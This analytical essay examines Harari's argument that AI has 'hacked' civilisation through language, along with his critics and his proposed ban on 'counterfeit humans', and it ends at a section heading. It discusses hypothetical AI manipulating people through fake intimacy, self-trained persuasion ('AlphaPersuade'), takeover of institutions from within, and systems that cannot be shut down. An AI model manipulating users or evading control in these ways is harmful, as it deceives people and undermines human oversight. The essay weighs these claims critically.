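# Yuval Noah Harari's claim that AI has hacked the operating system of human civilisation

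## Where the claim came from: shared stories, "hacking humans" and ChatGPT (to March 2023)

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, best known for *Sapiens*, an internationally bestselling history of the human species. He trained as a medievalist but has spent much of the past decade writing and lecturing about technology.

In April 2023 Harari argued, in *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, that computers had hacked language, on which all of society depends. He compared language to an operating system, the software that every other program on a computer relies on, because societies use it to make and change their laws, money, religions and agreements. Most of the argument was older than the essay, with some of it coming from his work on why humans cooperate and some from his warnings about surveillance. He had set out much of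 it in The New York Times the month before.

### Why strangers cooperate

In *Why humans run the world* (2015), Harari argued that only humans can cooperate flexibly with any number of strangers. He would bet on a chimpanzee to survive if the two of them were alone on an island, but he would back a thousand humans against a thousand chimpanzees, because the chimpanzees could not work together. Chimpanzees cooperate only with animals they know. Bees cooperate in large numbers, but rigidly, and cannot get rid of their queen and set up a republic when conditions change. Harari attributes human cooperation to imagination. People invent a story, spread it, and persuade millions of others to believe it. Those who believe the same story follow the same rules, so strangers can trade, worship or fight on the same side.

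Money is Harari's standard example. Nobody can eat, drink or wear a dollar bill, but a stranger will accept one in exchange for bananas because he expects the next person to accept it too. The buyer and seller don't need to share a religion or a country. Harari remarks that even Osama bin Laden, who hated American politics and culture, was fond of American dollars. Money loses its value if people stop believing in it. Harari told Edwards (2024), in *Humankind's Comparative Advantage*, that changes in Bitcoin's price reflect changes in people's trust in the story about it.

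Harari treats nations, human rights and legal systems the same way, since people can touch a mountain but not the United States. He calls such things "fictions". In Klein's interview *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion* (2026), he used the word for anything that people made up instead of finding it in the laws of physics, and distinguished it from a lie, which the speaker knows is untrue. The US Constitution is openly a fiction in this sense, since it begins with "We the people" and includes a procedure for amending it. A shared fiction exists because many people believe the same story about it.

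On this theory, anyone who can tell persuasive stories to enough people can change the institutions that depend on those stories. In 2015 this gave no particular reason to worry about computers, because Harari described inventing and believing such stories as "something only humans can do".

The theory is more convincing on why belief is necessary than on whether it is enough. Tax offices, courts and police also back the dollar. Harari rejected the cruder view that only force matters, telling Klein that with brute force alone humans would still live in tiny bands on the savanna. Klein then raised a subtler view, which he ascribed to the Trump administration and similar politicians, that large-scale cooperation has rested on a mixture of shared stories and domination. Harari called that a different argument and turned to nationalism, which he praised as one of the most successful stories people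 have come up with. He didn't say how much cooperation depends on stories and how much on force. If institutions also rest on enforcement, records and habit, then a machine that tells good stories has less power over them than the phrase "operating system" suggests.

### The formula for hacking a person

Until 2023 Harari's main warning about computers concerned the hacking of individual people and had little to do with storytelling. In 2018 he and Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of social media, discussed how people might make themselves harder to hack, in Thompson's *When Tech Knows You Better Than You Know Yourself*. He defined the term the following April, on stage at Stanford University with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. To hack a human being, he said in Thompson's *Will AI Enhance or Hack Humanity?*, is to create an algorithm that understands a person better than that person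 does, and can therefore manipulate, enhance or replace them.

He compressed this into a formula, which reached its best-known form at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2020. The Forum printed the speech as *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (2020):

B × C × D = AHH

B is biological knowledge of how bodies and brains produce feelings and choices. C is the computing power to apply that knowledge to millions of people at once. D is data about the particular people being hacked. AHH stands for the "ability to hack humans" and also spells a scream. The quantities have no units and nobody could calculate with them, but multiplying them implies that if any factor is close to zero, so is the ability to hack humans. Harari used this to explain why the Gestapo and the KGB, which lacked all three, never managed it.

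His example was North Korea in twenty years' time, where everyone has to wear a bracelet that records blood pressure, heart rate and brain activity around the clock. A citizen hears the leader on the radio, claps and smiles, but is angry. The bracelet supplies the data, biological knowledge links the readings to anger, and computers match them for the whole population. The citizen is in the gulag the next day.

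Data from inside the body was central to this warning. Harari told Li that his biggest fear was AI researchers talking to biologists, because "really" hacking people would take data from their hearts and brains, not just their search words and shopping habits. In October 2021 he told CBS News that companies and governments had so far tracked where people go and whom they meet, and that the next phase was "surveillance going under our skin". At the time, he wanted governments to regulate the ownership of data. He thought research in biology and computing would not stop, and that data was the easiest of the three factors in his formula to control.

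Li was not persuaded. She worried about the "super-hyping" of AI, a remark that Stanford HAI's *The Historian and The Technologist* (2019) also records, and said that systems of the kind Harari described were decades away at least. She added that he spoke as if an all-powerful AI would face no laws, institutions or rival groups of people. Harari replied that the bar was low. An algorithm need not know people perfectly, only better than they know themselves, and most people do not know themselves well. He offered his own case: he realised that he was gay only at 21, and thought that even a very stupid AI would have noticed years earlier. ("I'm not so sure!" said Li.)

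That example doesn't fit the formula well. Harari did not say what the algorithm would have watched, but nothing in the story requires a sensor under the skin or any advance in brain science. An ordinary record of what a teenager looks at might be enough. So the biological factor, which he dropped in 2023, was perhaps never as essential as the multiplication implied.

### What ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed

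A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that produces new text in reply to what a user gives it. In a March 2023 talk, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Harris and Aza Raskin, a technologist who works with him, explained that developers take a sentence from the internet, remove some words, and have the system predict the missing words or the ones that come next. Each error leads to small adjustments in the numbers that make up the model, and the predictions become good over an enormous amount of text. To answer a question, the model predicts a likely next word or piece of a word, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Raskin stressed that the method also works on images and speech. An image can be treated as a row of patches and speech as a string of short sounds, and the system predicts the missing piece in the same way.

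The design behind these models dates from 2017. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on one of them, to the public, while some other large developers were holding theirs back for testing, as On the Media's *I, Robot* recounted. Harris and Raskin said it had more than 100 million users by the time of their talk. GPT-4, a stronger model, followed on 14 March 2023. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023) described it as more reliable, more creative and better at following intricate instructions than its predecessor. Within days, users were documenting their attempts to start companies with it, according to Mollman's *A.I. is 'seizing the master key of civilization'* (2023).

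ChatGPT let most users, for the first time, get fluent prose on almost any subject, immediately and at almost no cost, from a machine that could also hold a conversation. This was awkward for Harari's theory, because he had held that only humans could make up the stories on which societies run, and ChatGPT could at least write such stories.

### The New York Times essay of 24 March 2023

Harris and Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against the harms of social media, were using this argument before GPT-4 came out and credited it to Harari. In their talk, Raskin quoted him as saying that AI is to the "virtual and symbolic world" what nuclear weapons are to the physical one. Raskin then explained that laws, nations, religions and friendships all depend on language, so a non-human that can produce persuasive narrative is like a "zero-day vulnerability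 for the operating system of humanity". (A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers can exploit before anyone has a fix.) It is not clear from the talk whether Harari or Raskin came up with the computing metaphor, but the theory behind it is plainly Harari's.

Ten days after GPT-4's release, the three men published *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (2023) as a guest essay in The New York Times. It contains nearly everything Harari would say in April. "Language is the operating system of human culture," they wrote, and AI's new mastery of language meant it could "hack and manipulate" that system. They imagined AI absorbing the whole of human culture and producing political speeches, manifestos and holy books for new cults. They warned that people, who have always seen the world through stories and images made by other people, might soon see it through those made by a non-human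 intelligence.

Harari and his co-authors broke with the Davos formula in a passage about films. In *The Matrix*, machines control humanity by wiring human brains into a computer network. The co-authors argued that AI with command of language could trap people in a world of illusions without "implanting any chips in our brains", and that if it needed anyone shot, it could get humans to do it by telling them the right story. This argument no longer required the bracelet or biological knowledge. Between 2020 and March 2023, the danger Harari described had shifted from systems that could read a person's feelings from inside the body to systems that could write what people read and hear.

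Two years later, in Keio University X Dignity Center's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025), Harari said he was paying less attention to biotechnology because AI was advancing far faster. When he wrote *Homo Deus* a decade earlier, he had thought such developments were perhaps hundreds of years away.

The essay keeps part of the older warning, though. It describes an intelligence that knows how to exploit the "weaknesses, biases and addictions of the human mind" and how to form intimate relationships with people. It does not explain how a language model would acquire such skill without the data that Harari used to think necessary. Harris and Raskin had sketched one way in their talk, which they called AlphaPersuade. Two AI systems each receive a secret topic, and each tries to get the other to speak well of it. They play millions of rounds, much as AlphaGo became unbeatable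 at the board game Go by playing against itself, and end up more persuasive than any human. This was a thought experiment. The rules of Go determine who wins, whoever is playing, but winning at AlphaPersuade depends on persuading another machine, and that skill might not carry over to people.

The essay's historical evidence is social media, which it calls humanity's "first contact" with AI, and one that humanity lost. The AI in a news feed didn't write posts but chose which ones each user saw, favouring whatever drew the most reaction. The essay argues that even this primitive AI was enough to increase polarisation, damage mental health and unravel democracy, and that the harm had gone unrepaired because too many institutions had come to depend on the platforms. The second contact was with language models. Raskin called the first kind "curation AI" and the second "creation AI".

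To support their claim about the first contact, Harari and his co-authors linked to Wall Street Journal reports on what Facebook knew about division among its users and about Instagram's effect on teenage girls, and to a poll on how many Republicans still believed that Joe Biden had not won the 2020 election fairly. These are reasons to think that the feeds did harm, but they fall well short of showing that the feeds unravelled democracy. Harari made a better argument in Center for Humane Technology's *Yuval Noah Harari* (2024). He said that political conversation had broken down in the United States, Israel, France and Brazil, so the cause was unlikely to be peculiar to any one of them. But those countries have more in common than their apps, and the comparison can't separate the effect of social media from that of everything else that changed over the same years.

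Harari, Harris and Raskin attached a date to one prediction: "By 2028, the U.S. presidential race might no longer be run by humans." They did not specify what running a race involves. Harris and Raskin had earlier been more specific, and bolder, when they told their audience that 2024 would be "the last human election". They expected human candidates to remain, possibly as figureheads, while AI wrote the campaign messages and tested them across the whole population. Bots (software accounts that post or converse automatically) would spend years befriending voters to persuade them, and the side with more computing power would win.

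The essay ends with a request to world leaders. The first step, the authors wrote, was to "buy time" to upgrade nineteenth-century institutions for a world with AI. They pointed out that drug companies must test new medicines before selling them, and rejected the worry that caution would let China win, arguing that uncontrolled deployment could itself make the West lose. They named no law, agency or test, an omission Mollman noticed on the day of publication.

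### The pause letter

Harari also signed an open letter that was circulating that week, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called for a six-month pause. The letter is dated 22 March, but Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) gives 29 March as the day Bengio, Mila's founder, and hundreds of others signed. A press release carried by AAP (2023) lists Harari first among the main signatories, and TechPlugged's *Tech Leaders and AI Experts Call for Six-Month Pause* also lists Harris and Raskin. The letter's page now shows 31,810 signatures.

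The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to one. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that everyone followed them. Research on existing systems could continue.

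No such pause took place. When an interviewer reminded Harari of the letter in October 2024, he called it "a PR trick" and said nobody had really expected everybody to stop. Raskin, beside him, thought it had worked as publicity, because he recalled that people weren't talking about the risks of AI before the letter and everyone was afterwards. That gives the letter too much credit, since ChatGPT had already been out for four months. Harari still wanted companies to develop AI more slowly, so his remark is best read as a judgement about tactics.

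The signatories also listed policies for governments to adopt, including new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarking, which marks AI output so that people can tell it from real content. The watermarking proposal is the closest thing Harari signed or wrote that March to the law he asked for in April, which would require an AI to disclose that it is an AI.

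## The argument of the essay and the speech, step by step (April 2023)

The Economist put Harari's essay online on 28 April 2023, according to the economist Pierre Lemieux, who replied to it at Econlib. The next day Harari delivered much of the same text, often word for word, in his speech *AI And The Future Of Humanity* (2023) in Montreux, Switzerland. He spoke at the Frontiers Forum, a science conference that was discussing the ecological crisis, and the forum posted a video of the speech on 14 May.

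The speech, which is the fuller version, opened with two conditions that science fiction usually sets before machines become dangerous: they must become conscious, and they must learn to move around the physical world as well as people do. Harari said that AI was still far from both. ChatGPT showed no sign of consciousness, and the date at which driverless cars would dominate the roads kept being pushed back. But he thought that neither condition mattered, because a system with a good enough command of language can get people to act for it. His argument therefore doesn't depend on sentient machines, killer robots or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at almost any mental task. When an online questioner asked whether artificial general intelligence might already exist, Harari said he thought it very unlikely ("We wouldn't be sitting here"), and added that far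 more primitive AI, in social media, had already caused enormous political chaos.

A philosopher in the audience asked why he had moved from "artificial" to "alien" intelligence, since the second word suggests a life form. Harari replied that "artificial" was wishful thinking, because it implies that people are still in control. He said the systems increasingly learn by themselves, and their builders admit that they don't know how the systems work. He thought AI was getting close to being a form of life, and noted that fungi are alive without being conscious. In a 2024 interview, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he used "alien" more narrowly, to mean that AI processes information and makes decisions in a fundamentally different way from humans. That claim is easier to defend, but language models learn from what people have written, so "alien" describes their workings better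 than their output.

He also told the forum that "Nobody knows how to pull the plug anymore", which was untrue of chatbots that a few companies ran on their own computers. He made a better version of the claim in 2024, when he said that people could shut down one malfunctioning system but not billions of them spread through the world's hospitals, schools and armies.

### From language to institutions

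Both versions rest on the same chain of reasoning:

1. People make their institutions in language.
2. AI now produces language better than the average person does.
3. Earlier media only spread what people had created, but AI creates new content.
4. AI can therefore come to shape culture, and through culture the institutions that people live under.

Harari's most famous sentence, in the opening paragraph of the essay, goes further than any of these. He writes that AI has gained remarkable abilities with language and has "thereby hacked the operating system of our civilization". With "thereby", he treats gaining an ability as if it were already a takeover. Somebody who learns the programming language of a bank's software has not yet broken into the bank. In the speech he said that AI was seizing a "master key" to every institution "from banks to temples", partly because people use language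 to give their bank instructions. But a bank pays out because the instruction comes from the account holder, however badly it is written. Harari had been more careful in his Davos formula, which concerned only the *ability* to hack humans.

Harari's reply, which he made fully in the 2024 interview, is that people are giving AI the access it lacks. Banks use it to decide on loans, and companies use it to decide on job applications. Harari compared such systems to a corporate tax lawyer, who would be helpless on the savanna but has more power inside the American legal system than all the world's lions, because she knows how to use it. In his view, AI takes over institutions from within, as a kind of bureaucrat. This argument is stronger than the one about storytelling but different from it, because a system that turns down loan applications has power only because a bank put it there, and would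 have that power even if it couldn't write a sentence.

The first premise leaves out force, which Harari discussed in his earlier work. In *Sapiens* he wrote that markets by themselves offer no protection against fraud and theft, so political systems have to support "police forces, courts and jails". The chapter *Building Pyramids* describes how taxes on 40 million subjects of Qin China paid for an army of hundreds of thousands and a bureaucracy of more than 100,000 officials. It adds that most networks of human cooperation have served oppression and exploitation. He argues that force also needs cooperation, because even prisons and concentration camps function only when thousands of strangers coordinate their actions.

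That is a good answer to anyone who thinks force could replace stories, but it doesn't show that a better storyteller could redirect the prison guards, who also have wages, superiors and colleagues watching them. One of the chapter's own examples counts against that idea, since scribes kept copying the Code of Hammurabi long after his empire had fallen. The April examples have a similar problem. Harari names Sam Bankman-Fried, Elizabeth Holmes and Bernie Madoff as people who created little real value but were very capable storytellers. Their stories brought in billions of dollars, but then customers wanted their money back, or the blood tests didn't work, and all three were convicted of fraud. Reason's *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari* contains a related complaint about his later account of the fall of the Roman Republic, which concentrates on information networks and leaves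 out the failure of land reform.

The second premise changed overnight. In the essay it is a question about what would happen once AI became better than the average human at telling stories and writing laws. In the speech, AI is already gaining a mastery of language that surpasses average ability. Harari tried to demonstrate this on his audience. He had just told them a story, he said, and it had probably moved them. He promised that he had written it himself with the help of a few other people, but could they be absolutely sure? A year earlier they could have been. (The essay ends on the same trick: "This text has been generated by a human. Or has it?")

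Models have improved so much since 2023 that the premise is now far easier to defend. But the demonstration leaves out that the audience was listening because a bestselling historian was speaking. The same words from an unknown chatbot would have carried less weight. "Better than average" is also a low standard for what Harari has in mind, because average writers don't produce the world's constitutions and scriptures.

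### A new author or a new printing press?

The third premise is that AI differs from every earlier medium because it can create new ideas and, in time, a new culture. "A printing press cannot create a new book," Harari told the forum. He accepted that AI would largely imitate people at first.

In the Science article *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) rejected the contrast. They argued that large models belong with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as technologies through which people use what other people know, and are not intelligent agents. A market price condenses many facts about who can make what and who wants it. A language model similarly condenses a huge amount of text, and loses much of the detail. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing, through a machine, with thousands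 of earlier job applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. People mistake the machine for an agent because they find it hard to think about large systems except as characters in a story.

In 2024 Harari answered that AI "is not a tool. It's an agent." The owner of a printing press decides what to print, but an AI can start to make such decisions itself. As evidence he again cited social media, whose algorithms spread hate and fear although nobody had instructed them to. But an agent in this sense needs no purposes of its own, because it only has to produce results that no person chose, as markets do all the time. The two sides are therefore closer than their vocabulary suggests, since Farrell and colleagues themselves mention the 2008 financial crisis, which built up in the housing market while central banks were watching other things.

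The objection does not refute the fourth step either. Farrell and colleagues think that calling models cultural technologies "increases rather than decreases their potential impact", because print, markets and bureaucracies were central to the social transformations of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They disagree with Harari about who would do the shaping, and expect power to move towards the people who can make full use of the models. Their case is weakest on novelty. They wrote that models tend to be least accurate in situations that are rare in their data or entirely new, and that making them larger would not by itself turn them into agents. Models have since become much better at original work and at carrying out long tasks on their own. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi, two of the four, still called it a category error to see models as self-motivated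 agents in the making.

### Scriptures and the end of human-dominated history

The first threat Harari describes is to culture, and his main example is the conspiracy movement QAnon. Its followers collected anonymous online messages called "q drops" and interpreted them as sacred text. As far as he knew, people had written all of these messages and bots had only helped spread them. Harari thought that AI might soon write the holy books of a new cult. Religions have always claimed a non-human source for their scriptures, which would then be true for the first time.

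He then turns to the "end of human history", by which he means only the end of the part that humans dominate. He defines history as the interaction between biology and culture. People need food and sex, and laws and religions shape how they meet those needs. If AI took over culture, people would still have the same needs, but AI would create the laws and religions. He says people might soon live inside the dreams of an alien intelligence. He compares this to Plato's prisoners, who mistake shadows on a cave wall for reality, to the demon that Descartes feared was deceiving him, and to maya, the world of illusions in Buddhist and Hindu thought.

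I think the comparison with the cave sits awkwardly with his own theory.

If nations and money are fictions, people have always lived in Plato's cave, so illusion itself can't be the danger. The difference would be that AI creates the fictions instead of people. But Harari describes AI as having no consciousness or feelings, so it has no dreams for anyone to live in. Either a person or company is directing the system, in which case humans still dominate history, or culture drifts in a direction nobody chose. The second possibility is more interesting, but he doesn't develop it.

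A shared fiction also has to be roughly the same for everyone who believes it, but the AI in Harari's political examples adjusts its message to each listener. Millions of personalised scriptures would be more likely to break up a religion than to found one. Farrell and Shalizi describe a more plausible kind of AI scripture, a model that applies an official doctrine to cases its authors never considered. For instance, it might explain what China's "dual circulation" economic strategy means for makers of ball bearings. They add that such a model might give people radically different answers depending on how they phrase the question.

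### Intimacy and the scarcity of attention

The second threat is that people will become attached to AI systems, which can then change their opinions. Harari calls this "fake intimacy", because the attachment requires no feelings from the AI. His evidence is the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed publicly in June 2022 that LaMDA, the chatbot he was working on, had become sentient. Google fired him. Harari thought the claim was probably false, and it interested him more that Lemoine had risked a lucrative job for a chatbot. He asked what else AI could induce people to do if it could influence someone to take that risk.

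The case shows less than the question implies. Lemoine wanted to protect LaMDA. He didn't buy a product or vote for a politician because LaMDA recommended it, which is how Harari warns that intimacy could be used. If Harari is right that LaMDA had no feelings, the case does show that a system without feelings can inspire strong loyalty. It also casts doubt on the disclosure rule at the end of the essay, because Lemoine knew he was talking to an AI.

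Harari's other example is an online argument. People might soon spend hours discussing abortion or the Russian invasion of Ukraine with a bot they believe is a person. He says it is pointless for them to try to change the bot's declared opinions, while the bot learns more about them the longer they talk and can tailor its messages accordingly. Even a person who persuades the bot, which is often easy to do with chatbots, gains nothing, because a bot has no vote.

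In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) gave reasons to doubt that easily generated text would do much political harm. They argued that misinformation was already abundant and free, yet the average internet user consumed very little of it. A small group of very active users consumed most of it, and they differed from other users in their strong partisanship or distrust of institutions, not in having better access. More supply would not increase demand or attention. To shift the balance toward misinformation, generative AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news. They acknowledged that their evidence came mostly from rich democracies.

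This is a strong objection to what Harari says about mass-produced fake news and political manifestos, but it mostly doesn't address his point about intimacy. In a footnote, Simon and colleagues set aside the possibility of chatbots forming relationships with people at scale and then feeding them misinformation, which they considered entirely speculative at the time.

Readers of Lemieux's post at Econlib argued about this. One wrote that "Attention is scarce, not text" and asked how a bot would begin a conversation with him when he didn't answer calls from unknown numbers. Lemieux thought the number of bots mattered, and asked him to imagine 100 million of them all arguing that QAnon was right. Another reader had a better example, the "wrong number" text scam, in which a stranger may chat for weeks or months to build trust before asking for money. Enough people reply to make the scam profitable,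 and its main cost is human labour, which a chatbot could replace. The same would apply to political persuasion. Someone who chooses to talk to a chatbot every evening is already giving it the attention that a fake news story has to compete for.

### The oracle

Harari thought people might come to use a single AI adviser as an all-knowing "oracle", which would influence their opinions even without fake intimacy. If the oracle could tell them the news and recommend what to buy, they would have little reason to search with Google, read a newspaper or look at advertisements. In the speech, he said there was a chance that the entire advertising industry would collapse within a very short time, and that "the people and companies that control the new AI oracles" could become extremely powerful.

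That last danger is the familiar problem of a few companies controlling access to information, which hardly requires an alien intelligence. Farrell and colleagues, who take the opposite view of what AI is, also warn that the owners of centralised models may be able to keep the benefits of efficiency for themselves at the expense of others, including the people who produce the information. Harari's prediction leaves out those producers. An oracle can report today's news only if somebody has found it out, so it might ruin newspapers but would still need journalism. Advertising might well survive too, because a company whose chatbot tells millions of people what to buy could sell that influence to advertisers.

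### Democracy as a conversation

The third threat Harari describes is to democracy, which he calls a conversation. He told the forum that in a dictatorship one person dictates everything, while in a democracy many people talk about what to do, which requires language. If AI hacks language, he argued, it could destroy people's ability to hold meaningful public conversations, and therefore destroy democracy.

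In March Harari had argued that uncontrolled AI could make the West lose to China. In April he argued that this was because authoritarian regimes could contain the resulting chaos more easily than open societies. He added a point about timing that is not in the essay. Democracies regulate things by discussing them, so a democracy that waits until its public conversation has broken down will have lost its means of regulating AI. By then only authoritarian methods might work. This is a good reason to act early, even for someone who thinks the breakdown is unlikely.

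The claim that democracy would be destroyed is harder to accept, since democracies also have elections, courts and legislatures. Harari has more or less made this objection himself. In the 2024 interview he said that democracy needs a range of "self-correcting mechanisms", including courts and free media, and he advised dictators not to rush to embrace AI. Powerful subordinates assassinated, overthrew or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, he said, while no emperor fell to a democratic revolution, and an AI would be a subordinate that no dictator could control. In SpotMedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators* he called dictatorships "far more vulnerable to algorithmic takeover than democracies". An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the media.

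These remarks don't strictly contradict what he said in April 2023. A dictator might survive AI propaganda and still lose control of his own government. But if Congress and the courts can resist a manipulated president, then democracy is more than a conversation, and damage to the conversation would not end democracy overnight. Farrell and Shalizi draw on recent research to give another reason to doubt that AI favours autocrats. A regime that suppresses open dissent also suppresses the data from which an AI could learn to predict it.

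### A drug regulator for AI

The March essay had compared AI with new medicines but named no agency to check it before release. In April Harari asked for an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration for new technology and said "we need it yesterday". In Montreux he said that governments must immediately ban the release of any more revolutionary AI tools until developers had made them safe. He would let research continue, just as laboratories may study a virus without releasing it. His ban would have applied only to release, whereas the pause letter he had signed in March would have stopped developers from training their most powerful systems.

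The comparison with medicines has a weakness. A drug acts on one body at a time, so a trial can compare patients who took it with patients who didn't. Harari was mainly worried about AI's effects on culture and public conversation, which a company can't observe by giving a model to a few thousand testers. A regulator could check whether a model manipulates individual users, but Harari didn't propose that or any other specific test.

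An editor in the audience objected that it is very hard to build a nuclear reactor in a basement but quite easy to train an AI there. Harari answered that the most powerful systems still needed so much computing power and money that only a few corporations and governments were leading their development. A week later, one of Lemieux's readers pointed to a document, purportedly from inside Google, as evidence that open-source developers were doing the same work far more cheaply.

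Lemieux objected to the regulator on principle. He accepted part of Harari's worry and described two races, one to build something like intelligence and the other to educate people well enough that robots, or tyrants using robots, could not dominate them. He thought the future would be bleak if the first finished before the second. But he called it a "tragic illusion" that the state would protect people from the robots "instead of unleashing the robots against disobedient individuals". Lemieux thought it much less risky to leave AI free, so that individuals, companies and decentralised governments could share it.

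This objection is partly unfair to the essay, because a drug regulator doesn't own or operate the drugs it approves. But Harari's own theory makes it more serious. If language is the operating system of a society, an agency that decides which language models the public may use has far more political power than one that approves medicines. Harari could answer that a handful of unelected companies already held this power. Lemieux's alternative does little about that, or for the people who are losing his second race. The disclosure rule, which Harari called the first regulation he would suggest, would have given officials much less to decide, because companies could release what they liked as long as people knew when they were dealing with an AI.

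## The ban on "counterfeit humans": from proposal to disclosure laws (May 2023 to 2026)

In April 2023 Harari asked only that an AI tell people it is an AI. Three weeks later he began comparing undisclosed AIs to counterfeit money, and in July he proposed prison sentences.

### From The Atlantic to Geneva

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett was the first to compare fake humans to counterfeit money, in an essay The Atlantic published on 16 May 2023. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes it at length. Dennett argued that AI now lets anyone make "counterfeit people" who can pass for real online, and that governments must outlaw both making them and passing them along. He modelled this ban on laws against counterfeiting money, a crime many societies punished with death because it undermined trust.

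Harari took up the idea in a Lisbon talk that its organiser, the Fundação Francisco Manuel dos Santos, dates to 19 May, three days after Dennett's essay. According to CFHU, a Canadian charity that supports the Hebrew University, he asked governments to outlaw the counterfeiting of humans, so that an AI would have to warn users that they were talking to a machine. He also said that stopping the technology's development "is not going to happen", less than two months after signing a letter that asked for a pause.

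In Lisbon, then, the ban was the April disclosure rule under a new name. But a ban on posing as a human can differ from a disclosure rule. A bot that posts about an election as "Susan" and never mentions that it is a bot breaks a disclosure rule, but it breaks the ban only if using a name and a profile photo counts as posing.

*Tech execs should face '20 years in jail' for letting A.I. bots* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Harari, speaking at the UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva, called for 20 years in jail for anyone who fakes people and for those who allow fake people on their platform "without taking effective countermeasures". He said technology companies would then quickly find ways to keep fake people out. Dennett had been harsher. Aether Mug's *What's the Deal With Counterfeit People?* quotes him as saying it would be reassuring if executives and their technicians risked life in prison,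 as well as billions in restitution.

But Harari would ban less than Dennett. He told the summit that people could go on creating such bots, as long as they did not pass them off in public as real people. An AI doctor could be extremely helpful if patients knew it wasn't human. Counterfeiting law is stricter, and usually punishes the forger as well as the person who spends the forgery. The difference makes sense, because a machine that talks like a person has many honest uses and a forged banknote has hardly any. But it also makes Harari's ban harder to enforce, because police can seize a forger's printing press before anyone spends the notes, while the software would be legal until somebody passed it off as a person.

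The law professor Frank Pasquale had applied the word to AI before either man, proposing in his 2020 book *New Laws of Robotics* that robots and AI "should not counterfeit humanity". In an interview published by Brooklyn Law School, he objected to research meant to make people believe that a machine has human emotions and sensations. He thinks this is dishonest because feelings such as anger and sympathy depend on having a body. His rule would therefore forbid a chatbot that admits to being a machine from saying it missed you, which Harari's rule would allow. Another of Pasquale's laws would require an AI always to indicate who created, controls and owns it. This may be more useful for political bots, since a voter who learns that "Susan" is software still doesn't know who is paying for it.

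Harari has kept calling for the ban. In September 2023 he told a London audience that AI should not masquerade as human and that bots should not have freedom of speech (Taylor, 2023, *'Sapiens' author says AI is an alien threat*). He also proposed a tax on large AI investments to pay for regulation. In his book *Nexus* (2024) he credited Dennett with the comparison and extended the ban beyond deepfakes (fabricated recordings or images) of particular people to any attempt by a nonhuman agent to pass as human.

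By March 2025 Harari's emphasis had moved to the companies. At Keio University in Tokyo, according to the university's X Dignity Center, he said that a user who makes a fake video should not necessarily be punished unless it causes harm, but that a company that knowingly recommends hateful conspiracy theories to millions should be accountable. He added that social media companies should make sure that what they promote is true, which is a much larger demand than a ban on fake humans because somebody has to decide what is true.

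At Davos in 2026, according to The Christian Post, Harari said that bots had acted as "functional persons" on social media for at least a decade, and that anyone who objected should have done so ten years earlier. In Geneva he had said that there was no law against creating fake people because it had been technically impossible until then. Both remarks can be true if the older bots only followed, liked and reposted, while the newer ones can hold a conversation. But the older bots also deceived people about how many humans held an opinion, so part of the case for a ban predates ChatGPT.

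### People have no security marks

A law against counterfeit humans must require either AIs to be marked or humans to be certified, because people, unlike banknotes, have no official issuer to give them marks that any shopkeeper can check. Without either requirement, platforms have to guess who is human.

Dennett proposed that developers watermark whatever their AI systems produce, and that phones, computers and televisions warn users when they detect the watermark. He compared it to the EURion Constellation, a pattern that lets many copiers detect banknotes and block copying. He wanted "horrific penalties" for anyone who disabled the watermarks, and wanted companies to be liable for misuse of their products.

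Dennett's scheme reverses the way banknotes are marked. Central banks mark genuine notes, so a note without the mark is suspect. Dennett would mark the fakes instead, so unmarked text could be written by a human or generated by AI and stripped of its mark. Large companies would probably comply, but a fraudster who runs a downloaded model on his own computer has no reason to, and he is the one people most need to detect.

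If the marks are missing, a platform that wants to avoid Harari's penalty has to look for bots by their behaviour. Suppose it has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 5% are bots, and a detector that catches 95% of bots and wrongly flags 2% of humans. (The numbers are only illustrative.) The detector flags 47,500 of the 50,000 bots, but also 19,000 of the 950,000 people. So 29% of the flagged accounts belong to humans, although the detector is wrong about only one human in fifty. The share gets worse as the ban succeeds and bots become rarer:

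| | 5% of accounts are bots | 1% of accounts are bots |
|---|---|---|
| Bots flagged | 47,500 | 9,500 |
| People flagged | 19,000 | 19,800 |
| People as a share of flagged accounts | 29% | 68% |

To cut the human share of flagged accounts to 5% in the first case, while still catching as many bots, the detector could wrongly flag only one person in 380. Harari's penalty would instead push platforms to wrongly flag more people, because an executive who faces 20 years in prison for leaving bots online, and nothing for blocking real people, will tell his engineers to flag more accounts.

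Detecting bots tends to lead to certifying humans, because people wrongly flagged as bots will want their accounts back, and the obvious way to identify them is to ask for evidence that they are human. Proof of personhood is a technical method of showing that a real, unique human is behind an account. Mollman mentions Worldcoin, a startup cofounded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which offers such proof with an iris scanner and a cryptocurrency system. He also quotes Elon Musk, who said in March 2023 that Twitter would recommend only verified accounts because nothing else could realistically deal with swarms of AI bots.

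Certification would make it expensive to run a million fake accounts, the case that worries Harari most, but it would do less to stop a single one. Unlike the marks on a banknote, which are part of the note, a certificate is attached to the account and doesn't show who wrote a given message. A certified human can paste in a chatbot's replies, or rent the account to someone who does.

### Who is harmed, and who gets watched

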